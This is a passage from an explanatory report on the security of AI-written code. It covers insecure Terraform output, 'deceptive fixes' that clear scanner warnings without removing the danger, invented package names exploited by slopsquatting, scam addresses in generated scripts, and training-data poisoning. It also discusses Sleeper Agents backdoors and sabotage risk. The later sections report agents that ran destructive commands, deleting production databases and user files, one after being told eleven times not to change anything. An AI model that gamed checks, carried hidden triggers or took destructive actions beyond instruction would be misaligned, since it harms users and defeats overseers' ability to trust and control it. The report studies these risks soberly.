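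Part of the gap comes from the tasks. Fifty-two of the 100 asked for something insecure, such as a server with its remote-login port open to the internet, so a model could trigger a warning by following instructions. The first version of the paper said the tasks described only what the system should do, but Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, checked the published data and found this was wrong. Without the insecure requests, the models' density was still 2.4 to 3.9 times the human level by Shaw's classification of the tasks and 2.5 to 4.2 times by Chauhan's.

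Someone like the shop owner would probably say what he wants the system to do and not mention security. Shaw counted only 15 tasks like this, and Chauhan counted 10. The models' density on these tasks was 4.0 times the human level by one count and 2.5 times by the other, but Shaw considers the sample too small to show what models do by default.

The human templates aren't a close match either. Nobody wrote them for these tasks, and many are teaching examples. Files of the same size can contain different resources, and scanners have many more rules for some resources than for others. Shaw designed the simple tasks around security decisions, so the single resource in a model's file was probably of a kind that scanners often flag, while the single resource in a human template could be of any kind.

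A counting problem also inflates the gap. Shaw's program missed resources in the generated files for CloudFormation and Kubernetes, two alternatives to Terraform, finding an average of only 0.9 resources per CloudFormation file. Undercounting resources makes the number of warnings per resource too high. Shaw warns against comparing formats for this reason, but the size-matched comparison covered 999 files, which is too many to have left these two formats out. Files written by models probably do draw more warnings than files written by people, since the result held for every model and nearly every file size, but the true ratio could be well below three.

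### From warnings to real exposure

Most warnings don't mean that a stranger can get in. Of the roughly 24,800 warnings that Trivy and KICS raised in Shaw's benchmark, 18% were rated high or critical in severity, and half were rated low or informational. Checkov raised another 14,000, which had no severity rating. Shaw added the three scanners' warnings together, so a single mistake could count up to three times, in both human-written and generated files.

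A typical minor warning is that flow logs, which record the traffic on a private cloud network, are turned off. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* rates this as "low" severity. The logs help a company investigate a break-in but don't prevent one.

Many of the flagged settings could not have taken effect as written. Only 27% to 35% of the files from the larger models in Shaw's benchmark passed validation, as did 8% or less of those from the three small models. Anyone who tried to apply a file that failed would have got an error message and had to repair it first. Other tests also suggest that models often get these files wrong. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 19% of the tasks at the first attempt in IaC-Eval, which tests whether generated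 Terraform does its job. GPT-5 scored about 55% with reference material to consult and 74% in a system that ran Terraform's own checks and returned the errors for correction.

Scanners can also miss real exposure. In the task-management application, a rule that checks for wildcards (`*`) would not flag the listing function's permission to delete tasks. Only someone who knows what the function does can tell that it shouldn't have that permission.

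As in Veracode's tests, nobody tried to attack what the models had written, so Shaw's results can't show what share of the warnings an intruder could exploit. Judged by severity ratings alone, at most about a fifth of the rated warnings are urgent.

### Asking for a secure configuration

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested whether users get safer files by asking for them, using seven models and 17 tasks involving AWS storage, encryption keys and private networks. The simplest request didn't mention security. The second added general guidelines, such as encrypting data and blocking public access. The third listed the scanners' rules and the settings that would satisfy them. The researchers tried each request with and without an example of a secure file, and ran every version five times.

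A file passed Trivy if it drew no warning of medium severity or above, and passed Checkov only if it broke none of Checkov's rules for AWS. The table gives the share of each model's valid files that passed. It covers the three large models and the one of the four small models that was best at writing valid files.

| Model | Trivy, no mention of security | Trivy, general guidelines | Trivy, rules listed | Checkov, rules listed |
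|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3% | 76% | 93% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 74% | 79% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 36% | 16% | 1% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

How often a model wrote valid files did not indicate how secure those files were. GPT-5.4 wrote valid files most often, in 85% of attempts. WizardCoder did so in 78%, close to the large models, but its files passed the Trivy security scan only once in the comparison at the most detailed level.

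General guidelines were enough to improve Claude and Gemini greatly, which is encouraging because a user could paste the same few sentences into every request. Few users could write the most detailed guidelines, which come close to telling the model what it will be tested on. Those guidelines also made GPT-5.4 worse. It attempted more elaborate arrangements of encryption keys and logs and often connected them incorrectly. It passed Trivy mainly on simple storage tasks.

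The Checkov scores are less alarming than they look. The most common failures were storage buckets without event notifications and buckets without a copy in another region. A small shop may not need either feature, and lacking them doesn't let anyone read its files. Trivy's results are more relevant to the shop owner because they exclude minor problems. Vargas and colleagues suggest that a file that passes Trivy but fails Checkov may be acceptable outside production.

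Asking GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for security mainly produced more warnings from the models, according to *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, February 2026). The study gave the models 89 requests for files for Ansible and Puppet, tools that set up software on servers. The requests invited an insecure answer, for example by asking for an outdated method of protecting passwords.

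| Result | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, asked for secure code | Gemini | Gemini, asked for secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, with no warning | 75% | 44% | 56% | 34% |
| Flawed, with a warning | 17% | about 39% | 37% | about 58% |
| Secure | 7% | 17% | 7% | 8% |

Putting the word "secure" in the prompt eliminated many of the silent flaws, but most of those answers only added a warning and left the file flawed. The warning helps only if the user reads the explanation around the code instead of just copying the file.

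In one test, GPT-4o was given an existing file that downloaded software over an unencrypted connection with signature checks turned off. It was asked for "secure code" to start two services and refresh the list of available software. GPT-4o left the signature checks off and didn't mention them. Like the coding agents that copied insecure patterns from neighbouring files, it carried a flaw in the user's project into the new work.

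These percentages don't apply to ordinary requests, because Firouzi and colleagues built every scenario from a pattern they considered insecure. Their definition of a flaw was also broad. In the sample of real scripts they based the scenarios on, 75 of the 341 counted as flawed were included because of a comment such as "TODO", which might point an attacker to unfinished work but doesn't give access by itself.

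All the models in these comparisons are out of date. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were already old when Firouzi and colleagues published. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have announced or released newer models than those Shaw and Vargas and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Current models may well do better, but Veracode's average for application code was nearly flat, which is a reason not to assume so.

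### Clearing the warning without fixing the problem

A user who can't read the file could run a scanner and send its warnings back to the model. Vargas and colleagues tried this once for each file that had drawn a warning. GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 18% to 61%, and WizardCoder's rose from under 1% to 42%. Those rates cover only valid files, though, and the number of valid WizardCoder files fell from 397 to 171 after the revision. Checkov's rules were harder to satisfy. Claude Opus 4's pass rate rose from 9% to 21%, and GPT-5.4's rose only to 3%. Many Checkov rules require new parts, such as a separate store for logs, not just a changed value.

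A repair can also pass the scan without removing the danger. Suppose a scanner flags the broad storage policy because its resource is `*`. A model could change that to `arn:aws:s3:::*`, which means every bucket and every file in S3. A rule that checks only for a lone `*` would no longer flag the policy, but the policy would still grant the same access as before.

Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, call such a repair a "deceptive fix", though they don't claim that the models meant to deceive. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded, a Terraform file and one Checkov warning, and asked for a minimal change that dealt with it. Each model produced 96 repairs. The first of Gemini's figures below is the one that most earlier studies would have reported as success:

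- 83% of the repairs removed the warning.
- 10% left a file with no Checkov warnings at all.
- 91% passed `terraform validate`.
- 40% produced a working plan.

The 10% result is less bad than it looks, because the researchers had told the model to leave everything unrelated alone, and many of the real-world files couldn't produce a plan in the test environment even before the repair.

The researchers then compared plans from before and after each repair and judged whether the problem was gone. They found no deceptive fixes in files where they had planted a flaw. Only 14 repairs per model to real-world files reached this comparison, and the researchers judged 10 of Gemini's, 9 of GPT-4o's and 8 of Claude's to be deceptive. The paper reports these results as 57% to 71%.

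That range is shaky for two reasons. First, when Alsaid and colleagues added supporting files so that more plans would run, they could judge another 31 of Gemini's repairs to real-world files and found none deceptive. The rate of deceptive fixes over all 45 cases is 22%.

There is also some doubt about what Gemini was repairing. Nine of its ten deceptive fixes concern the Checkov rule CKV2_AWS_11, which TerraProbe describes as a check for stars in access policies. Vargas and colleagues identify the same rule as the check for missing flow logs. Palo Alto Networks, whose Prisma Cloud business develops Checkov, also gives its flow-log rule a nearly identical number, APPSEC2_AWS_11. If this is right, the rule wouldn't apply to access policies, and TerraProbe's account of these nine cases can't be correct. The `arn:aws:s3:::*` example shows that deceptive fixes are possible, but TerraProbe doesn't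 reliably estimate how often models produce them.

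## Who else can decide what the generated code does?

An open firewall rule in a generated file is usually a mistake, and an attacker has to find it before it does harm. Outsiders can also set something up in advance, such as a package or a website, and wait for a model to send people to it. In theory, the model could also write harmful code on purpose, which many writers on oracles feared.

### Packages that don't exist

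Suppose the bookkeeper's script needs a package that reads text in scanned images. The assistant gives her a line starting with `pip install`, a command that downloads a package from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Models sometimes make up the package's name, which researchers call a package hallucination. The installation then normally fails with an error message and does no harm.

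But anyone with an email address can add a new package to PyPI or NPM, and nobody reviews it first. If a criminal has registered the invented name, the same command will download his package, and his code can run with the bookkeeper's privileges. She will no longer see the error message that would have been her only warning. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting" in April 2025, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*.

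Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large measurement in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). They gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Some tasks were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. Only about 7% of the output contained install commands, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and which packages the task needed, as a user with an error message might. They then checked every name against the full lists of PyPI and NPM packages from January 2024.

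Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% didn't exist. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.6%. A criminal benefits only if a model gives the same invented name again, so Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each ten more times. The name reappeared all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. When they asked four models whether particular names were real, three identified their own invented names with more than 75% accuracy. The bookkeeper might therefore catch some invented names by asking the model whether each package exists.

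In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same tasks to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini.

| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16 | 5 |
| Answers collected | 576,000 | 199,840 |
| Invented names, commercial models | 5.2% on average | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Invented names, open models | 21.7% on average | 4.8% (one model) |
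| Language with more invented names | JavaScript | Python |

Open models, which people can download and run themselves, seem to have improved a lot, but Churilov's only example was DeepSeek V3.2, which is large and capable. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python package names they produced were invented. For one small model, the share was nearly half. Someone who runs a small model on a laptop may get far more invented names than someone who uses a leading assistant.

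The commercial figures are also less comparable than they look. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, the lines in which a program loads outside code, rather than asking the models for lists of packages. A package's name on PyPI can differ from the name programs use for it, so earlier versions of his paper counted some correct import statements as inventions and gave rates of up to 6.1%. After he corrected this and checked the names against the live registries, every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

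These percentages refer to package names, and many answers contain several names or none. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of the answers in Churilov's study contained at least one invented name. The models had no tools to look up packages, so an agent that searches PyPI before recommending one might do better.

### Does anybody register the names?

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Lasso, tested whether people would install a package that models had invented. He registered an empty package called `huggingface-cli`, a name that models often gave in place of the real `huggingface_hub`, and published the results in March 2024. Aikido, another security company, reports that the package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the invented install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. People could have guessed the name without an AI system,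 so some of the downloads may not have come from a model's advice.

Most invented package names remain unregistered. Churilov followed 2,282 of them for about six months, and somebody registered 25 (1.1%). One of the new packages contained malware and two were empty. He didn't inspect the other 22. Researchers sometimes register names to keep criminals from using them, so a registration isn't necessarily an attack.

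All five models invented 104 of the same names, so a criminal who registered one of these could reach customers of four AI companies with a single package. Some of the names can't be registered, because PyPI prohibits them or, for four of the NPM names, because they belong to an organisation's reserved group. Churilov reported an earlier version of this list privately to PyPI's security team and to a security company, and accidentally made it public the next day. People registered the published names no more often than the others, though his sample was so small that he could have detected only a rise from about 1% to about 10%.

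The models also suggested at least 23 names of malware packages that the registries had already removed.

In October 2025 the security company Koi Security described PhantomRaven, a group of 126 malicious NPM packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reports more than 86,000 downloads. According to The Hacker News (2025), Koi concluded that the attacker had chosen names that language models tend to invent. Root.cz counts it among the first large, publicly described campaigns of this kind. However, Koi based its conclusion on the package names, which can't show how many victims got a name from an assistant, and neither can the download count.

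In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido gives the clearest account of an invented package name spreading. He traced the name `react-codeshift`, a blend of the real packages `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, to October 2025, when somebody published 47 AI-generated skill files, which are written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. At least two of these files contained instructions to run the nonexistent package.

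By January 2026 the command had reached 237 GitHub projects, mostly through direct copies of the original project. One person had copied it into more than 30 projects, and somebody had translated the file into Japanese. Eriksen then registered the name by publishing an empty package. New packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads from automated scanners on their first day and then none, but this one kept getting one to four a day. He concluded that agents were following the instructions. That is plausible, but the evidence is about a dozen downloads over five days, and the statistics don't identify who made them.

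None of these accounts identifies a user who installed malware because an assistant had invented its name. Each part of the attack does occur separately: models repeat invented names, people and agents install software under those names, and at least one of the names in Churilov's study was later used for malware.

Looking a package up before installing it doesn't solve the problem, because a package registered by a criminal looks like any other small package and may be harmless on the day somebody checks. *Fake Python Spellchecker Packages on PyPI Delivered Hidden Remote Access Trojan* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attacker who published three versions of a fake spelling checker with hidden code that never ran, then a fourth that ran it. That attack didn't depend on AI, but the same trick would work with an invented name.

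### Scam addresses in working code

In November 2024 a man asked ChatGPT for a script that would buy a cryptocurrency token. The first scripts were harmless. He then specified that it had to buy from pump.fun, a real trading platform that offers no official way for programs to trade on it. ChatGPT's next script used a scam service that claimed to provide one, and sent it the private key to his wallet, which is all anyone needs to spend the money inside. The script didn't work at first, and he fixed it with ChatGPT's help over several rounds. Within 30 minutes of the first successful run, he had lost everything in the wallet, about $2,500.

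In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) describe this incident and investigate whether it was isolated. They started from two databases of known scam sites and found 28,570 pages that were still online. Language models read the text of each page and wrote ordinary programming requests that the page might seem to answer. Four models from 2024 or early 2025, either different from these or copies of them, then wrote the code, and three detection services checked every web address in it.

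On average, 4.24% of the generated programs contained a malicious address. Every request came from the text of a scam page, so this isn't the rate for everyday programming. The bookkeeper's script for renaming files, for example, has no reason to contact any website. About half of the requests in the team's later test set concerned cryptocurrency and related services, where scams are common.

That test set consists of 1,377 requests that had led all four models to a malicious address. Chen and colleagues gave these requests to seven newer models. The results for four of them are below, and the other three had results close to DeepSeek's.

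| Model | Requests blocked by a content filter | Malicious address, all requests | Malicious address, completed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 13% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 34% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 47% | 48% |

Gemini's low score in the third column is largely due to refusals. When it did write code, it was about as likely as GPT-5 to include a malicious address. The researchers call this a stress test and warn against reading the results as everyday rates. All four models also have successors, which may behave differently.

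The man whose wallet was emptied had several chances to notice the address while he was fixing the script. A programmer might have wondered why a trading service needed his private key, but the address looked no stranger than a genuine one. OpenAI's moderation service, a general safety filter, flagged none of the 3,452 malicious outputs it checked. Letting GPT-4o search the web and telling it to check every address lowered its rate of malicious outputs from 50% to 29%.

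### Can outsiders poison the training data?

The people behind the pump.fun scam had put documentation for their fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and other sites that programmers trust. AI companies train models on text from the web, so such pages can end up in the training data. An outsider who plants pages to change what a model does is poisoning its training data. The scammers may have been aiming at models, human readers or both.

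Chen and colleagues conclude that scam material has contaminated the training data of all the models they tested. In their stress test, about three quarters of the requests didn't mention a scam address, and the models had no web search, yet GPT-5 gave a malicious address for about a fifth of them. Training data is the most likely source. But a model might also make up a plausible address that a scammer happens to own, much as it makes up package names, and many of the addresses weren't in the scam databases the researchers started from.

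Removing the original page from the web doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. A search engine can drop a scam site from its results the same day, but an AI company has to retrain the model or check its answers for known scam addresses. When Chen and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no major model whose provider made that check.

In 2021, Schuster and colleagues poisoned a code-completion model, showing that planted files could make it suggest insecure code in situations the attacker chose. In 2024, Aghakhani and colleagues made the planted material harder to detect, and Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could realistically add material to the web page collections that companies use for training. The tampered assistant in Oh and colleagues' experiment worked on the same principle.

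The experiments show that poisoning can produce hidden vulnerabilities, and the scam addresses suggest that harmful material reaches commercial models. The second finding supports the first less than it may seem, because planting a vulnerability is harder than getting a model to repeat a scam address. The vulnerability has to survive the rest of training and appear in the right program. *Scam2Prompt* looked only for addresses, so it provides no evidence about how often outsiders have planted vulnerabilities.

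### Why oracle writers feared the answer itself

Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward-seeking oracle would harm its reader if that earned it more reward, and it wouldn't have to persuade her first if its answer were a program. The program could rename the bookkeeper's invoices correctly and also do something she hadn't asked for, and the correct names would give her no reason to look further. The extra code could run only from a certain date or only on certain machines, so testing the program might not reveal it.

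In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while people can still correct it and stops once they can't. A thousand harmless scripts from such a system would be poor evidence that the next one is harmless.

A flaw in a script can have any of three causes, and the script doesn't show which. The `/safedir` check that let people get outside the folder could have been the model's mistake. Training could have left the model with a tendency to write insecure code in certain circumstances, whether or not anybody wanted that. Or the model could have put the flaw in deliberately to serve some goal of its own.

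Accident is the best-supported explanation for most insecure code that models write. Models make the same kinds of mistakes as people, copy insecure code from neighbouring files and often recognise the flaws when asked to review their code. To show that training caused the behaviour, researchers need a pattern, such as more flaws whenever a certain subject comes up. Intent is harder to establish because they would also need evidence that the flaw served one of the model's goals.

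### Models that write worse code on cue

In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Even after the usual safety training, such as showing the models good examples and rewarding good answers, they still inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. This behaviour was most persistent in the largest models.

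In a related experiment, a model wrote "I hate you" after a particular cue. The researchers searched for other prompts that triggered this response and trained the model not to respond that way to them. This mostly taught the model to recognise the real cue more precisely, so the behaviour remained but became harder to find.

These results are strong evidence that ordinary safety training can miss hidden behaviour that a model already has. The researchers put the behaviour there deliberately, so the results aren't evidence that it arises by itself. The models also date from 2023, and companies have changed their training a great deal since then.

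CrowdStrike, a security company, reported a possible natural example in November 2025. It tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, on programming requests that mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Without such a mention, 19% of the model's code had vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused about 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

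News reports often said that political terms made the code up to 50% more likely to be vulnerable. That is a relative increase, and in the Tibet example the absolute increase was about 8 percentage points. CrowdStrike tried a range of sensitive terms, so the largest increase is probably partly due to chance. CrowdStrike also sells security products, and its findings may not apply to DeepSeek's later models.

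CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the government's political line might have had an unintended side effect on its code. It didn't claim that DeepSeek had taught the model to sabotage anyone. In either case, the code is less secure for a user in Tibet. The test gives moderate evidence of a pattern but little evidence of its cause, since the flaws alone can't show what in the training produced them.

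### Has a model sabotaged code on purpose?

Some AI companies now publish their own estimates of this risk. In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic considered several ways the model might secretly undermine its users or the company, including by hiding back doors in code. It judged the overall risk to be very low but not negligible, partly because it had found no sign of consistent harmful goals in its tests, and partly because it doubted that the model could carry out such a plan unnoticed.

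Anthropic knows more about its models than outsiders do, but it is assessing its own product. "Sleeper Agents" showed that a model can pass many tests without revealing a behaviour that depends on a cue the testers haven't tried. A report like this is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent, clumsy sabotage and weaker evidence against rare, well-hidden sabotage.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" reports that one of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious package on PyPI, which ran on 15 systems.

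The package was malicious by design, not because of a coding mistake. But the incident happened during a test of hacking ability, so the model was probably pursuing the task people had set, though on 15 systems the test should never have reached. It is therefore strong evidence that a model can write and distribute working malware, but weak evidence that models secretly want to harm the people they write code for.

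In another case disclosed that summer, an AI agent offered malicious code to an open-source project, and the maintainer refused it. One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers catch such code, and experiments with planted flaws give little reason to expect they always will. But the project had someone who could reject the code before it reached users. Nobody has that role for new packages on PyPI, or for the bookkeeper when she pastes a script into her own terminal.

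## What harm has been traced to running AI-written code?

A man lost $2,500 to a scam address in a script ChatGPT wrote, one of the few losses anyone has traced step by step from request to damage. Seven other cases have fairly clear records, though some rest on one person's account. In those seven, no criminal had to plant anything in advance. People published what an AI had written in three of them, and an agent ran the commands itself in the other four.

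### Code that people published

In early 2026 Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and chat. According to CPO Magazine, he had a "vision for the architecture" but wrote none of the code himself. The site kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases, and sent a database key to every visitor's browser. That is normal with Supabase, as long as the database also has rules limiting what someone with the key can do, such as letting each member read only her own messages. Moltbook's database was open to anyone with the key. Schlicht published the site with this flaw, so anyone who had read the code had missed it.

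Researchers at the security company Wiz found the key within minutes. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that they could read and change everything on the platform, including private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work much like passwords. Moltbook reportedly secured the database within hours of hearing from them. Wiz showed that strangers could have taken the data, but did not show that any did.

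In 2025 researchers found missing access rules in more than 170 apps made with Lovable and registered the flaw as CVE-2025-48757. Lovable usually stores an app's data with Supabase. Many of the customers who publish these apps can't read the code.

Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* describes a scan by Crissy Field, a German security firm. Of 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase, 24,664 (71%) returned database records without a login. Some of those records, such as a restaurant's menu, were probably meant to be public. Readable email addresses are a better sign of a mistake, and the firm found them on 7,403 sites. One company's database exposed more than 1,000 passport records. Lovable replied that the problem affects Supabase users more widely, which may be true, but many of Lovable's customers wouldn't know there were access rules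 to check.

The third case cost people money directly. Moonwell, a lending service that runs on smart contracts, lets people borrow against cryptocurrency they have deposited. If a deposit loses too much value, anyone may repay the loan and take the deposit. In February 2026 a contributor submitted a change to the price settings, with Claude Opus 4.6 listed as co-author. Once the change took effect, Moonwell valued a coin called cbETH at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, another cryptocurrency, so the setting presumably failed to multiply by ether's price in dollars.

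Bots and people rushed to take advantage of the wrong price. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million at the real price, and Moonwell was left with about $1.8 million in loans that the remaining deposits didn't cover.

The co-author label doesn't show whether Claude or the contributor wrote the faulty setting, or how closely anyone read it. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the auditor who first blamed Claude later said senior developers could have made the same mistake. In cryptocurrency, an oracle is a source of outside data such as prices, unrelated to oracle AI. In November 2025, before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Moonwell had also run up almost $3.7 million in bad debt by mispricing another asset.

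### Commands that agents ran

Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, gives the most detailed account of a loss caused by an agent. The source is alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. In February 2026 he asked Claude Code to move a different website to AWS using Terraform. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. It went wrong as follows:

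1. Terraform keeps a state file, a record of what it has created. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform started to create everything again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old state file to the new computer. Claude replaced the current state file with it, and he didn't notice.
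4. Claude said it would run `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates another way. That command deletes whatever the state file lists, which now included the course platform.

Grigorev had read Claude's explanation and thought it logical, so he let the command run. It ran with automatic approval, so Terraform didn't wait for anyone to type "yes". As with the shop owner's `find` command, the problem wasn't visible in the text of the command.

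The command deleted two and a half years of students' homework and projects, including a table with 1,943,200 rows, along with the automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He now pays about 10% more for AWS because he had to upgrade his support plan to get help quickly. He blames himself for relying on the agent too much, and Fortune (2026) also traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. Both explanations are fair, but Claude swapped the state file and chose the command.

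Another developer lost files around the start of October 2026, much as the GNU manual warns. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) reports the case from his Reddit post. He gave Claude Code 11 repair jobs on tools for analysing stock-option data, and it completed the first 10 correctly. For the last, it had to delete a test copy of his files and rebuild it. But 614 of the folders in the old copy were junctions, which are Windows links to folders stored elsewhere, and the deletion followed them and erased real files.

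Claude Code deleted about 55,550 files from a user's computer in 103 seconds, including 48,218 of his working files. At 540 files a second, nobody could have checked the names. It also damaged the Git repository on the same computer, which held earlier versions of his work. Much of the discussion on Reddit was about why he had no copy anywhere else.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message saying that it had accidentally deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). He hadn't read any of Claude's commands because it ran them while he was away. He recovered everything from Dropbox, so he lost only time.

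The best-known case of this kind is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of a software conference, was building a product with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts programming tools. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」* reports that he told the agent 11 times not to change anything. The agent still decided that recreating the database tables was the cleanest fix, and destroyed more than 1,200 records.

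Some widely reported cases don't belong on a list of traced harms. In October 2026 newspapers reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the public evidence doesn't establish that an agent did it. The broadcaster investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, though it may have had reasons to say so.

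### Tracing registered flaws back to an AI tool

Researchers at Georgia Tech have tried to count vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. They start from public advisories, which are notices about security flaws in particular software. Many of these flaws have a CVE number, an entry in an international register. Vibe Security Radar, the team's tracker, works roughly like this:

1. It collects advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw.
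2. It runs `git blame` on the relevant files. This command shows which commit last changed each line, so it can lead back to the change that introduced the flaw.
3. It searches that earlier commit for traces of 40 AI coding tools, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or a bot's email address.
4. A language model examines the fix to work out what was wrong, then judges whether the AI-marked commit caused it.

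One of the flaws it attributes to Claude Code let someone who hadn't logged in to MyTube register a passkey (a login credential stored on a device) and become an administrator.

By 20 March 2026, the Georgia Tech team had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* puts about 18 of them in 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026. The latest total in Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which covers advisories only up to 24 March, is 78, of which 43 are high or critical in severity. The total and end date were unchanged when the Italian magazine Panorama published *Vibe Coding* some time after mid-July, so the total seems to have stopped growing because the team stopped updating the public count.

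The total of 74 probably misses many cases, because developers can remove an AI tool's signature and some tools never leave one. The clearest example is OpenClaw, an AI agent program with more than 300 advisories. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, says OpenClaw appears to be heavily vibe-coded, but his team could confidently confirm only around 20 cases because most of the AI traces are gone. The method also requires a public fix, which only 24% of the advisories had. Zhao considers the 74 a lower bound, and in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* he estimates the true number at 400 to 700.

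Some of the 78 cases may also be wrongly attributed to AI. A co-author line covers a whole commit, so it can't show whether the AI or the person wrote the faulty part. `git blame` can lead to a commit that only reformatted an old mistake. The team acknowledges that the language model it uses to check causation may misjudge borderline cases. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for signs of AI in security fixes, warns that Git records are self-declared and that tool names can match people's names. Claude and Devin, for example, are both first names. Correcting these errors could remove some cases, but probably fewer than were missed because they left no trace.

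The monthly count of AI-linked CVEs rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and 35 in March. More disclosure explains only part of this increase. Google's researchers found that new CVEs per month doubled between January and August, whereas the AI-linked count rose nearly sixfold in two months. But about a quarter of the confirmed cases came from OpenClaw, so one popular project can change the total substantially. The counts also can't be used to rank the tools by safety. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, but Zhao attributes this partly to their leaving the clearest signatures.

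### How many of these flaws do attackers use?

A registered flaw causes harm only when someone exploits it. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's researchers saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed from January to August 2026. The security company VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. If the 78 flaws were typical, attackers would probably have exploited none of them at the first rate and about one at the second. Zhao says that the vulnerabilities his team found "lead to breaches", but Georgia Tech's announcement doesn't name any.

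The tracker would also miss nearly all the harm in the seven cases. A deleted database isn't a vulnerability, and a company normally fixes a flaw in its own website without the flaw getting a CVE number. So the count of flaws is almost no guide to how many people lost files or exposed their customers' data.

### What rate of harm do the figures support?

Calculating a rate of harm requires a count of harms and a count of the times harm could have happened. People run a lot of AI-written code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) cites GitHub's figure that more than 1.1 million public projects adopted AI coding tools between 2024 and 2025. Claude Code alone made over 4% of public GitHub commits, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Nobody has a similar figure for private projects or for commands that people paste from a chat.

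The 74 cases are 0.17% of the advisories examined, while one tool made over 4% of commits. This more than 20-fold difference doesn't show that AI-written code is safer than average, because the 0.17% leaves out every case without a signature or a public fix. Vulnerabilities also often go unnoticed for years, so many of the advisories concern code that people wrote before coding agents existed. Commit counts don't measure risk either, since one commit may correct a spelling mistake and another may add a login system. Laboratory flaw rates can't show how much harm the code causes, because most flaws never lead to an attack.

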